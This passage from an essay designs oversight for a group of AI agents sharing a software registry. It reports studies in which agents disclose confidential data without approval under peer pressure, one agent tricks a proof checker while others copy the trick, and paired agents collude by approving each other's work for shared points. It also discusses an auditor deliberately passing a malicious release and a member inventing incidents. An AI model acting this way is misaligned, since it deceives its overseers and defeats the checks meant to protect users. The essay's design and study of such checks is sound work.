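A second study offers similar but less precise evidence about group influence. Seoul Shinmun's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) reports that researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill and elsewhere tested six models in simulated workplaces. Under normal conditions, agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5 percent of cases. The researchers also tested combinations of three influences: a colleague's advice to skip a safeguard, a memory of past exceptions, and a superior's order to get approval later. The rate was 60.1 percent with two of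 these influences and 50.3 percent with all three. These totals don't isolate the effect of the colleague's advice, so they neither confirm nor contradict Check Point's result on direct urging.

If seeing a breach does lead other agents to commit their own, some punishments could backfire. Members following a simple tit-for-tat strategy might respond to a breach by openly dropping the waiting period themselves. Every agent reading the channel would then see several members drop it at once. It would be safer for the registry to suspend the offender while the other members keep to the waiting period.

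### Who audits the auditors?

Most members will rely on an auditor's verdict rather than rebuild packages or read logs themselves, so the auditor needs checking too, particularly if A's principal owns it.

The agents could check one another's work. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared the results. One agent found a way to trick the automatic proof checker. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents could study the trick, and some copied it despite clear instructions not to cheat. Others examined the suspicious proofs, warned their colleagues and proposed repairs. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model alone can't explain why some cheated and others exposed the cheating.

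Agents review each other less reliably when they share a reward. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports an experiment in which pairs of agents often approved each other's work without the evidence their rules required, because approval earned both agents points.

The group can also test an auditor by planting harmless releases that look malicious. If one release in twenty is planted, an auditor that approves everything unread has a 64 percent chance of being caught within 20 releases and a 95 percent chance within 60. This test catches lazy auditors, but a careful auditor that wants to let one particular release through would pass it. Only an independent second review is likely to stop that release.

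Someone also has to receive complaints. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes an escalation path for AI systems that report their own producers. A report goes to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator, and urgent cases can skip the company. The design hides the reporter's identity but includes safeguards against false reports. For the five agents, the last step could be a person all the principals have accepted in advance. Whoever is at the top will always be unaudited, so it helps if that person's decisions are public and seldom needed.

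### Changing the protocol without starting again

New kinds of attack will make some terms obsolete. If the members have to renegotiate the whole text each time, any of them can dispute its share of the costs again.

They can avoid this by agreeing in advance on how particular terms will change. In 2025, the CA/Browser Forum set a schedule that will cut the lifetime of website certificates to 47 days in steps, without another vote. Since new attacks can't be scheduled for, agents can also agree on rules that change a term in response to evidence. For example, if a malicious release goes undetected for more than three days, the rule could lengthen the wait from three days to seven for the following month.

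If the wait returns to three days automatically when that month ends, A would have to persuade a majority to keep it at seven. If it stays at seven until someone proposes a change, and A controls the proposals, A can keep the longer wait by proposing nothing.

Such a rule needs reliable reports of attacks. Writing in SC Media, the founders of AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, argue that companies should report agents' failures in a common format, anonymously if necessary, and that standards should change when the same safeguard keeps failing. They cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Their company would gain from such a system, though their argument doesn't depend on that. If reports are anonymous, A could invent incidents to trigger the longer wait, so a report should count only after someone with no stake in the waiting period has confirmed it.

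The members can settle future costs in the same way. Suppose a review costs 100 units, and A, B and C pay 45, 33 and 22 percent of it. If a new threat makes the review more expensive, they can keep those percentages until the cost reaches about 113 units. Beyond that, C would pay more than the 25 units the review is worth to it. If the agreement requires them to renegotiate when the cost exceeds 110 units, they can avoid new talks over small increases and still have warning before C has a reason to leave.

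Even an uncontroversial change needs a transition period. If the members' programs enforce the wait only while their hashes match, the first member to install a new version would appear to have broken the agreement. Each program would have to accept both the old and new versions for a few days.
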